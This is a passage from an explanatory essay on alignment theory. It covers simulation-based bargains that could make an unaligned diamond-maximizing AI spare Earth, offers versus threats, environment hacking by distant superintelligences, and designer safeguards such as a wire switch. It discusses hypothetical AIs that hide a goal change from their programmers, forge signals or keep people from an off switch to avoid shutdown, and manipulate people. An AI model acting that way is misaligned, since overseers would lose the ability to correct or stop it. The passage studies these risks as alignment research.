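Soares also doubts that the successful humans would want to spend their resources this way. He guesses that one big universe is more than twice as good as two small ones, so saving a doomed Earth elsewhere would be a poor use of planets. Matolcsi replies that many people would obviously want to save it, and that a small minority could provide the resources. He also finds it odd to warn people that AI will kill their children and then decline to spend a billionth of the future's resources on preventing it. The diamond maximizer only needs to estimate how likely somebody is to spend resources this way, whether or not doing so is wise. Matolcsi is probably right that a large and varied civilisation would contain a few people willing to do it.

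A more serious objection is that successful humans may be too rare to offer much. The debate mostly assumes the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch. Soares points out that a person can be 50% confident of success without half of the branches succeeding. Perhaps the outcome is already settled and is the same in nearly all of them, but we don't know which it is. If humanity has failed and would have needed 75 lucky coin tosses to succeed, the successful branches have only $2^{-75}$ of the total weight. Even if the survivors in those branches gave away everything they had, they would struggle to buy a single star for the failed ones.

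An updateless agent can calculate how many planets successful civilisations would have to give AIs in return for sparing the Earth. Suppose that a fraction $w$ of civilisations like ours succeed, and that an AI takes over in each of the rest. If the AIs spare the Earth, they give up one planet in each failure. They gain overall if each successful civilisation gives them more than $(1-w)/w$ planets in total. If one in a thousand succeeds, this is 999 planets, which a civilisation with billions of galaxies could easily give up. If $w$ is $2^{-75}$, it is about $4\times10^{22}$ planets.

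The number of simulations doesn't appear in this calculation. A million simulated AIs that receive ten planets each have the same effect on the total as a single AI that receives ten million. Matolcsi agrees that this is true for an ideal maximizer, but he would still run many simulations, because the first AI to take over might not be ideal and might pay more attention to the odds that it is in a simulation.

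He also doesn't accept that the payers must come from branches that split off recently. They could have diverged from us 200 years ago, or be similar enough to us that our proposals are evidence about theirs. Soares replies that more distant relatives have many more doomed civilisations to save, and may not be able to tell which ones existed.

Matolcsi and another commenter argue that nobody working on AI safety can consistently believe a figure like $2^{-75}$. If one researcher's career reduces the chance of disaster by one in ten billion, and that researcher's birth depended on a single chance event decades ago, then that event shifted the odds by far more than $2^{-75}$. Soares answers that he works for the sake of worlds where his choices matter, and that Earth may not be in one of them. The consistency argument makes it hard to believe that success is this rare on average. But an AI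 that has already won may have good evidence that it is in one of the hopeless cases, and it will use its own estimate of $w$.

Soares's remaining objection was that the survivors wouldn't know which AI to reward. One AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and the survivors can't tell which kind killed their relatives in other branches. Matolcsi replied with a story about two AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants corkscrews. One is in a simulation and will receive ten real planets if it gives up a simulated one. The other is in base reality and will receive nothing. If neither can tell which it is, both should give up a planet, so the AI in base reality spares its humans even though nobody ever simulated an AI with its goal.

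Soares at first thought that the survivors' guesses would cover such an enormous range of possible worlds that a real AI could be almost certain it wasn't in a simulation. He withdrew this objection after Matolcsi proposed a bet and the two worked through the details in private. He still thinks the simulations are unnecessary, because wealthy aliens could approach the AI openly and buy its humans for more than the planet is worth. He expects that what happened next would depend largely on the buyers' whims and would more likely be weird than nice.

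A commenter suggests that an AI could, after taking over, simulate many young AIs that are free to pursue their goals, so that any young AI would expect to be one of those. This might work on an agent that cares about what happens to it inside a simulation, but not on the diamond maximizer, whose choice depends only on how likely it is to be in a simulation that offers a reward, compared with base reality. Simulations that offer no reward raise $p$ and lower $r$, and the two effects cancel. The AI could reward its simulated copies for refusing the humans' offer, but the reward would come from planets it was going to turn into diamond anyway.

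### Offers and threats

The simulators could also threaten to destroy diamonds in base reality unless the diamond maximizer does what they want. Unlike an offer, which gives the agent more than it would have had if the simulators had ignored it, a threat leaves it with less unless it obeys.

Suppose base reality contains natural diamonds equal in value to ten planets, and some simulators threaten to burn them unless the simulated agent spares the Earth. If they carry out the threat, the agent loses as much as it would gain from Matolcsi's offer, so a simple calculation gives it equal reason to accept either proposal. But simulators who can predict that the agent will refuse have no reason to make either one. An agent known to refuse offers therefore misses out on ten planets, while one known to refuse threats keeps its own planet and the natural diamonds are safe.

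A diamond maximizer should therefore want to be an agent that accepts good offers and ignores threats. Nelson's list of deterrence-proof AIs includes one that refuses both offers and threats, even when giving in would help it achieve its other goals.

Whether a proposal is a threat can depend on what the agent values. In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Soares says that some AIs would see the simulation plan as a threat and ignore it, because they care about the experiences of all their copies in proportion to how many there are. Suppose an agent wants the largest possible share of its copies to survive. At first its only copy is in base reality and will survive. Then somebody creates 999 simulated copies and says they will die unless they obey. If the agent defies the simulators, the share that survives falls from 100% to 0.1%, so it would have been better off if nobody had simulated it.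 An agent that instead wants the largest possible number of its copies to survive loses nothing, because the original still survives.

Matolcsi says he doesn't want to threaten anyone. An AI that refuses to cooperate would normally still get its server, and one that cares only about its own survival would get up to a 25% chance of surviving. He wants every AI to be glad that it exists, partly for moral reasons and partly so that other agents don't treat the plan as a threat. The plan achieves this for the agent that counts surviving copies, which would gain about 250 of them, but not for the agent that cares about the share of its copies that survive, which would still fall to about 25%. A diamond maximizer that counts only base reality doesn't care about the deaths of simulated copies, so for it ten real planets are clearly an offer, not a threat.

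Ignoring threats helps only if the simulators can predict it before they act. In 2004, the philosopher Adam Elga described a case where the threatener has already acted. Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him with exactly the same experiences, and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concludes that a rational Dr. Evil should surrender, but says he is "not entirely comfortable" with this. In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson guesses that Elga would not have surrendered.

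An AI might try to commit itself by becoming unable to understand threats before it learns anything about the world. Simulators who run a copy from the beginning would then see the commitment before they could make a threat. But they could decide in advance to punish AIs that do this, and an AI that expected the punishment might not make the commitment. There is no settled theory of who would win this contest. Matolcsi thinks the first AI to take over may not be sophisticated enough to resist. It might reason by causal decision theory, and he concedes that others could then exploit it.

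### Exploiting an agent that believes promises

Other people can make promises like Matolcsi's, and they can make the numbers as large as they like. If the diamond maximizer will spare the Earth for a chance at ten planets, someone else could ask it to leave Mars alone in exchange for a million planets, and a third person could ask for the rest of the galaxy in exchange for $10^{30}$. A commenter on Matolcsi's post warns that AIs that respond to simulations this way "might get mugged for all their stuff". This is Pascal's mugging again, with planets in place of people, and it works unless the agent's confidence in the promise falls as fast as the promised amount rises.

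The objection is strongest against promises that are huge and improbable, and Matolcsi's promise doesn't have to be either. If the simulators keep it in every simulation, the agent needs to be only about 9% sure that it is in a simulation. It could ignore every promise it considers less than 5% likely to be kept and still accept this one. Ten planets are also a tiny part of what a successful civilisation would own, and the agent can understand why the descendants of humans would want to save people like their ancestors. The mugger's promise has neither advantage. But if the agent thinks that simulators keep the promise in only one simulation in 10,000, and accepts because it is 99.9% sure that it is in some simulation, it is relying on a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

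An agent could also receive competing honest offers. Soares imagines an AI in another branch that offers to turn its last two planets into paperclips if a paperclip maximizer will turn its last planet into staples. A diamond maximizer might receive similar offers for the Earth, and since it can trade the planet away only once, it should take the best one. If the offers are genuine, this competition benefits the agent, but it is worse for the humans on the planet because whoever makes the best offer may not want them there.

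### Environment hacking

Simulators who offer or threaten take the agent's goal as given. They can sometimes change what the goal refers to instead, if the designer has defined it through the causes of the agent's inputs. Designers may have good reasons to do this. They might not be able to write down what they want, so they tell the agent to do whatever its programmers want, where "programmers" means the beings who cause certain keystrokes. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* explains how a superintelligence far away could take advantage of such a definition:

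1. The superintelligence simulates many copies of the agent, or many agents that it can't tell apart from itself, and gives them the inputs that the real one receives.
2. In the simulations, something chosen by the superintelligence causes the keystrokes.
3. The real agent works out that somebody probably runs such simulations and that it is probably in one.
4. It concludes that its "programmers" are probably whatever the superintelligence put there, and it tries to do what they want.

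This is environment hacking, which means simulating many copies of an agent to change what it considers the most likely cause of its inputs. Arbital credits Christiano with noticing the danger and Nelson with an earlier, less general version. Christiano commented that he would rather not have his name on it and that several other people had probably noticed the problem before he wrote about it.

As Arbital points out, the agent's own model of the superintelligence makes it vulnerable, even though the superintelligence sends it nothing. The superintelligence would prefer the agent to believe it is running simulations without having to run any, but an agent with a good enough model of it would know it was bluffing. It may therefore actually run them. This could be worthwhile, because simulating a young AI takes few resources, while the real one might go on to control everything within its reach.

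According to Arbital, the hack should work by default if three conditions hold. First, the agent reasons about what causes its inputs. Second, it believes that distant superintelligences care about what happens in its part of the universe and choose as if their decisions also settled what an accurate model of them would predict. Third, its goal depends on its beliefs about its surroundings in a way that somebody can exploit.

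Suppose a designer who can't define diamond gives an agent an archive of old photographs and tells it to make more of whatever they show. The photographs show diamonds that have since been lost. A superintelligence that wants the universe to contain more glass creates 99 copies of the agent and gives them photographs of cut glass that look identical to the originals. An agent that can't tell which of the hundred it is should be 99% confident that its goal is to make glass.

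| Action | Score if the photographs show diamond | Score if they show glass | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make 100 units of diamond | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Make 100 units of glass | 0 | 100 | 99 |

The original agent makes 100 units of glass, which its designer never wanted.

If the copies live in simulations, the designer could prevent this by specifying that only things in base reality count. Then, if the agent's photographs show glass, it could make little that counts, because any glass it made would be simulated too. But the superintelligence could put the copies on real planets, like the zoos described earlier, and glass made there would count.

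An agent that uses Yudkowsky's definition of diamond is safer, because a photograph can't change how many bonds a carbon atom has. But the agent still has to find carbon in its model of the world, and if it does this by looking for whatever caused the results of its chemistry experiments, it has the same weakness.

Christiano thinks a good learner would largely avoid the problem. In his comments on Arbital, he distinguishes a mild form, where the agent makes a few mistakes that people can correct, from a severe form, where it is 99.999% sure that it is in a simulation and might make tens of thousands. He regards the severe form as a failure of learning, because an agent that has predicted a hundred times that it is in a simulation, and been wrong each time, should be able to learn the general lesson. The earlier bound on the universal prior's errors supports him. Each mistake made at that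 level of confidence uses up about 17 bits of the bound, so if the true program is 500 bits long, a user of the prior could make only about 30 such mistakes.

The reply to Christiano is that a superintelligence might really run a million copies. The agent's belief would then be correct, and a safeguard that removes only false beliefs would not remove it. Also, a learner can correct a mistake only if its inputs reveal it, and the agent can make glass for a billion years without seeing anything that contradicts its belief about what the old photographs show.

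### Mu and the mumans

Kosoy gives the example of an AI that must learn what humans want through inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out someone's goals from what they do. An alien superintelligence called Mu has a strong incentive to simulate this AI. Mu's simulations contain "mumans", creatures that share Mu's values but pretend to be human in order to take over the learning process. If the AI thinks it is probably in one of these simulations, it will watch a real human make tea and conclude that it has learned something about how mumans pretend to be human.

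The AI can't dismiss the simulations as low-stakes, because it needs to know its goal before it can compare stakes. Mu interferes while the AI is still finding out what its goal is.

One participant in the discussion asked why the AI couldn't adopt a policy of acting as if it were outside any simulation. The AI in base reality would then learn the right values from real humans, even though the copies that Mu runs would still learn the wrong ones. On this view, Mu has no influence over an AI that refuses to consider Mu. The reply was that nobody knows how to specify which hypotheses the AI should ignore. The participant, who had assumed that the AI could simply leave them out, accepted the reply.

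Nothing distinguishes these hypotheses from the others, as with malign hypotheses in the universal prior. A rule for ignoring them would also have to cover mumans on a real planet, where there is no simulation to ignore. Whether a designer should try to prevent an AI from having such thoughts at all is a separate dispute.

An agent that accepts Matolcsi's offer still wants diamonds and will turn its ten planets into diamond. If it later learns that its world was real all along, it has lost one planet. The agent with the photographs would have no use for ten planets of diamond while it believed its goal was to make glass. If it learned the truth, it would find everything it had made worthless, and it might already have given its resources to someone who wanted glass. A policy of refusing threats wouldn't have protected it, because it believed it was pursuing its own goal and nobody had asked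 it to give up anything.

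## What are the dangers, and what could a designer do about them?

The people who build such an agent face at least four dangers, one of which is that it makes glass by mistake. Each danger arises under different conditions, so a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

**The agent may sacrifice the visible world.** This requires a goal that gives a simulated world little or no value, and a high enough chance that simulators exist and will respond. Any diamond maximizer is dangerous to people on its planet, because it would use the planet as raw material, but one trying to make diamonds there would at least preserve those it made. If it had stopped valuing diamonds on the planet, it might burn them to make a light that a monitor would notice.

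**The agent's behaviour may be impossible to predict from its goal.** This happens when its choices depend on worlds it has almost no evidence about, as AIXI-atomic's do. Testing might not reveal the problem in advance. AIXI-atomic makes diamonds as intended until it sees the results of quantum experiments, so it would pass any test its designers ran before then.

**Outsiders may influence the agent's decisions.** This requires the agent to be able to work out what they would do and to take it into account. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* gives an example of blackmail in which an AI considers what a simulated paperclip maximizer would do. The AI concludes that the maximizer will do something very bad unless the AI immediately changes its own goal to making paperclips and hides this from its programmers. Modelling outsiders can also do harm without any threat. A detailed model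 of a hostile superintelligence might take over the AI running it, and a detailed model of an alien civilisation might contain thinking beings whom the AI could wrong.

**Many systems may make the same mistake at once if they share the reasoning behind it.** Suppose a designer consults ten predictors and acts only if they all agree. If each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, all ten will be wrong once in $10^{20}$ decisions. If the errors all come from the same argument about simulators, all ten could be wrong once in a hundred decisions.

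### How many mistakes would the agent make?

In *We can imagine two regimes*, a comment on environment hacking, Christiano (2015) noted that errors of this kind can occur in every prediction system at once and last until a person corrects them. He thought the severity of the problem depended on how many errors there would be.

In the mild case, which Christiano calls the weak regime, people can limit the total damage by correcting each error, but only if no single error can do much harm. He calls this requirement "a very hard constraint". Suppose a thousand systems each make four errors before someone corrects them. If each error wastes a day of digging, the designer loses 4,000 machine-days. But if an error can hand a planet to somebody else, even one may be too many. He adds that designers face similar constraints for many other, less weird reasons.

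In the strong regime, where the AI is 99.999% sure that it is in a simulation and makes tens of thousands of errors, he blames a failure of learning. Yudkowsky replies that the AI's belief might be true, and concludes that a designer needs a remedy that works even then. A superintelligence could get around any other remedy by actually running the copies.

Christiano attributes the failure to an assumption the AI makes about itself, the "uniform prior over observers". An agent with this prior thinks it is equally likely to be any of the observers who have had the same experiences. He says that calling the agent's belief true or false presupposes too much philosophy.

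An agent that uses the uniform prior could keep making the same mistake. Suppose a superintelligence maintains 99,999 copies of the agent for every real one and keeps restarting them, as in Dai's argument. The new copies remember every uneventful day, so after a hundred such days the agent still concludes that it is 99.999% likely to be a copy.

AIXI would learn from days that pass without interference. Christiano points out that it competes with every predictor, including some quite simple ones that reject the simulation argument. Suppose one of these is 50 bits longer than a predictor that accepts the argument and gives a 99.999% chance of interference each day. Every ordinary day then multiplies the odds in favor of the longer predictor by about 100,000. After three days the two are about equally likely, and after four the agent is nearly certain that no interference is coming. Christiano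 leaves open whether AIXI would start out 50% or 99.999% confident that it was in a simulation, but he expects the figure to have no more than twenty nines.

The two seem to judge the agent by different standards. Suppose there are 100,000 versions of the agent, one original and 99,999 copies, and the superintelligence interferes with every copy. An agent that always predicts interference is right in all the copies but wrong every time in the original's world, where the designer lives. A designer can reasonably want a learner that does well in that world, whatever is true of most copies, so Christiano's answer works wherever the agent gets feedback. It doesn't help if the superintelligence plans to interfere only once, at an irreversible decision, because the agent would have no earlier failed predictions to learn from.

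### Could the agent just not think about aliens?

Arbital suggests designing the first AI so that it "just does not think about aliens, period". This would prevent blackmail and environment hacking, since a distant superintelligence can influence an AI only through the AI's model of it. It would also prevent the harms of running such models.

The advice is for AIs with limited jobs, which have no known need to think about distant superintelligences. Arbital makes an exception for a "Sovereign", an AI that acts autonomously on a very large scale. A diamond maximizer is much closer to a Sovereign. It wants as much of the universe's matter as it can get, so it has an obvious reason to find out who else is using that matter. Even a more limited AI might arrive at the subject by wondering why we see no signs of alien life, and the designer would have to stop it from asking that question, though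 any curious scientist would ask it.

A comment on Arbital's page about environment hacking calls this "pretty futile", given that humans can already imagine such scenarios. Christiano raises a related doubt in a comment that *distant SIs* reproduces from the page about modelling superintelligences. He finds it implausible that an AI with enough computing power to contain a hostile superintelligence won't already be thinking about how to think. It then matters whether the AI can judge its own robustness accurately, and he says designers essentially have to solve that problem anyway. He also thinks crazy-sounding concerns should meet a higher standard of proof, or researchers will stop listening to the real ones.

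Yudkowsky replies that he has in mind an AI with a great deal of computing power, whose designers have given it goals that lead it to use only a fraction of that power. If it models a hostile mind that has no such limits, that smaller mind might be more dangerous than the AI itself. He agrees that he wouldn't start with this problem when talking to people who already had trouble taking the subject seriously.

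A weaker version of the remedy is an alarm that goes off when the AI starts to imagine superintelligences imagining how to hack it. This would at least let the programmers stop the AI and investigate. But the alarm has to recognise that thought inside the AI, which may be as hard as recognising carbon inside an arbitrary program. Neither an alarm nor a ban on aliens would have helped with AIXI-atomic, because its giant computer doesn't need a builder.

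### Leaving simulations out of the decision

The designer could let the agent believe whatever it likes about simulators but have it choose as if its world were real. Such an agent would never sacrifice the visible world to influence its simulators. But as with mumans, nobody knows how to define the hypotheses it should ignore. The rule also might not cover a zoo on a real planet, since that isn't a simulation.

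*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers weighting hypotheses by influence instead. An untouched Earth will probably affect more of the universe than a zoo will, so a predictor could give more weight to places where its decisions would have large effects. But the designer has to define a large effect before the predictor has learned anything about the universe. If the rule overvalues some region of space, the aliens can regain weight for their zoos by giving them access to it. The post expresses pessimism about getting the rule right, and reports that Christiano was pessimistic too.

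A commenter replies that nobody has to write such a rule for an agent that already has the right goal, because that agent can use the leverage reply. An agent that still has to learn its goal by watching a teacher can't use that reply, as the case of the mumans showed. For that agent, the commenter suggests a two-part defence.

The first part lets hypotheses refer to the agent's own source code while adding very little to their length. A hypothesis can then include the instruction "find a place where this code is running" instead of long directions to a planet and a sensor. In the earlier example, simulators saved 60 bits because they knew what sort of machine to look for. With this change, the true hypothesis could be shorter by most of those bits too. It still might not get the most weight, because the code also runs in the simulations, but its weight would be comparable to that of the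 simulation hypotheses.

In the second part, the agent learns only from what the remaining hypotheses agree on. Suppose a human teacher and a muman would behave identically for the next year and differently after that. The agent can still work out what the teacher is trying to achieve this year and help with it. The false hypothesis loses weight whenever the two disagree and the agent sees what the teacher does, so the aliens would want the disagreement to come late. The commenter thinks this could produce desirable behaviour as long as the agent gives little weight to times it is unsure about.

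Another participant thinks this is a decent approach for a designer who is content with instrumental goals and plans to build on them in stages. It would suit an assistant better than a diamond maximizer, which wants its diamonds to last for a billion years and can't discount everything after the first year.

### Finding diamonds in the agent's model

A designer could also restrict the set of hypotheses. It would have to be larger than AIXI-atomic's, which was too small to describe our universe, but smaller than AIXI's, which is so large that nobody can identify the diamonds in its hypotheses. For example, a program might predict the webcam's signal by simulating another universe in which a civilisation makes the predictions. To count diamonds, the utility function would have to decode that universe, locate the civilisation, and identify a concept in its inhabitants' thoughts that resembles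 "diamond". Even then, it could get a count only if the inhabitants had kept one.

The designer might be able to exclude programs like this by requiring every hypothesis to be written in a causal language, which describes objects, their kinds, and how they affect one another. The language could still be general enough to predict any computable data. A simple example is a dynamic Bayesian network, which lists variables and specifies how each depends on others over time, so we can use it to find what causes a picture of a diamond. Unfortunately, a network can also imitate a computer running some other program, which hides the diamonds again. We can hope that in a richer language, the simplest accurate model of the world would already have diamond as one of its categories.

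The agent would then need a way to identify the right category. If it looks for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, a superintelligence can use environment hacking to change what it finds. It is safer to search by structure, for instance for objects that

- contain six particles of one kind, near six of a second kind and six of a third, and
- are bound to four similar objects in a tetrahedron, by sharing particles of the first kind.

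The designer doesn't need to know in advance how the model represents carbon, and can run the same search again whenever the model changes. But if the three kinds of particle are electrons, protons and neutrons, this description leaves out carbon-13, which Yudkowsky's definition includes. Carbon-13 has seven neutrons and makes up about 1% of natural carbon. If the designer drops the particle counts and keeps only the tetrahedron, the search will also find silicon, whose crystals have the same arrangement.

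A search like this would make the agent much more predictable, because it could carry its goal from one theory of physics to the next instead of looking for a universe that fits the old theory. The search wouldn't determine whether simulated diamonds count, since they have the same structure as real ones. But a causal model might at least show that a computer produces the pattern, so the designer could write a rule about it. All of this is still a hope, because the formula for carrying a goal from one theory to another is missing. Designers would also need a formal way to reason with a model that has several levels. An engineer does this informally, thinking about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when choosing the metal.

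### Asking the programmers

When the search finds more than one candidate, the agent could ask its programmers which they meant. This is usually better than acting on the most likely one. The agent with the old photographs was 99% confident that they showed glass, so it made glass. If its goal had required it to ask first, it might have made diamonds instead.

An agent that is meant to consult its programmers has to know who they are. If it is defined to consult certain beings made of carbon atoms and then learns that the universe consists of quantum fields, it may find no one to ask. If its programmers are defined as whoever causes the keystrokes, then environment hacking affects the answer as well as the question. The agent sees the word "diamond" on its screen, concludes that something chosen by a superintelligence probably typed it, and tries to work out what that typist wants.

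Asking the programmers what they want also does little if the agent's goal is already fixed. A diamond maximizer that counts only carbon in base reality has no reason to care whether its programmers now wish they had included simulated carbon.

### A switch that works whatever the agent believes

The agent couldn't reinterpret the answer if its rule mentioned only the signal and not the person who sent it. Arbital advises designers to think twice about any system that could cause a catastrophe purely because of its beliefs about its environment and that has no check that depends directly on its inputs.

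A designer could forbid the agent to do anything irreversible until a particular wire carries a 1. A superintelligence may be able to convince the agent that its programmers want glass, and can put a 1 on the wire in every copy it runs, but it can't change the wire's value on Earth. The original agent therefore sees a 0 and waits, even if it is 99.999% sure that it is in a simulation. This meets Yudkowsky's demand for a remedy that works when the belief is true, and it gives people time to correct errors, which Christiano's weak regime requires.

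However, an agent can forge the signal on a wire as easily as a picture of a diamond. If it wants to see a 1, it can try to set the signal itself or persuade the programmers to do it. The programmers also have to understand the agent's plans well enough to know when to refuse, and the designer has to decide in advance which actions are irreversible. An off switch is even more vulnerable to tampering, because a diamond maximizer that expects to make more diamonds if it keeps running has a reason to keep people away from the switch. So a remedy that relies on the wire works well against outsiders, but the designer needs some other way to keep the agent from tampering with it.

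### Teaching an AI that it is simulated

The remedies so far are meant to stop thoughts about simulators from controlling the agent. Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, instead proposes using those thoughts to make AI systems behave, by teaching them a worldview he calls Simulation Theology.

In this worldview, an optimizer in base reality runs our universe as a simulation and uses human lives to train a network for minds that it will deploy in base reality. The optimizer sees everything an AI does, so the AI can't deceive it. The optimizer may end the simulation if humans die out or stop producing useful data, and the data are useful only if people live freely and in varied ways. An AI therefore has a stake in human welfare, as well as a purpose to share.

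Habdank gives a condition for when the threat of termination should deter an AI. Let $p$ be its credence in the worldview, and let $q$ now be the chance that a harmful plan would lead the optimizer to intervene or end the simulation. If $L$ is the value the AI places on the simulation's continuing and $G$ is what it expects to gain from the plan, the plan is irrational when

$$p\,q\,L>G$$

For example, if $p$ is 1%, $q$ is 10% and $L$ is 10,000 units, the AI should reject any harmful plan that would gain it less than 10 units. Habdank argues that an AI can't really calculate this threshold, because it can't see how much harm the optimizer will tolerate, and should therefore do no harm at all. But he also says that if the worldview is true, the simulation has continued despite all the harm in human history. An AI could take that as evidence that $q$ is small.

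He has not tested any of this, and nobody has trained the worldview into a model. He proposes comparing nine versions of the same model, including one with no further training, one that learns only about the observer, one that learns only about the threat, one that learns an equally elaborate cosmology unrelated to alignment, and one that learns the required behaviour as plain rules. He says developers should prefer the plain rules if they work as well as the full worldview. A first version of the experiment needs only a prompt, so anyone with access to a model could run it now.

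A capable AI might see through the story. If Anyone Builds It says that "Smart AIs spot lies" when it discusses putting an AI in a series of small simulations. Habdank's answer is to avoid lying by telling the AI that people constructed the worldview and that its central premise is an open question, but this weakens the threat. He says he chose humanity as the simulation's purpose because that choice serves alignment, which is no evidence that humanity is the purpose. The AI can also imagine a rival optimizer that ends simulations in which AIs are too helpful. If the AI finds this optimizer as likely as the one Habdank describes, and both would react equally strongly, the threats cancel out.

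The proposal is weakest against an agent whose goal lies outside the simulation. Habdank relies on the argument that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay in existence. For a diamond maximizer that counts only diamonds in base reality, surviving inside a simulation is useful only if it can influence somebody outside. The worldview offers it nothing outside, because the AI never leaves and Habdank deliberately promises it no reward beyond the continuation of the simulation, since promising more would encourage it to seek power and resist being shut down. So $L$ is close to zero, and the threat barely deters the agent. The ten real planets in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* would appeal to it much more.

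Teaching the agent the worldview could even make it more dangerous to people. If human lives train a network that will operate in base reality, the agent could affect what happens there by influencing people. If it made enough of them love diamonds, the network might make diamonds. Habdank's optimizer would detect this plan and probably correct for it, since manipulated lives make bad data. But if the worldview is true, the agent loses nothing it values by trying and failing. It only has to weigh the attempt against the diamonds it could dig up if its planet is real.
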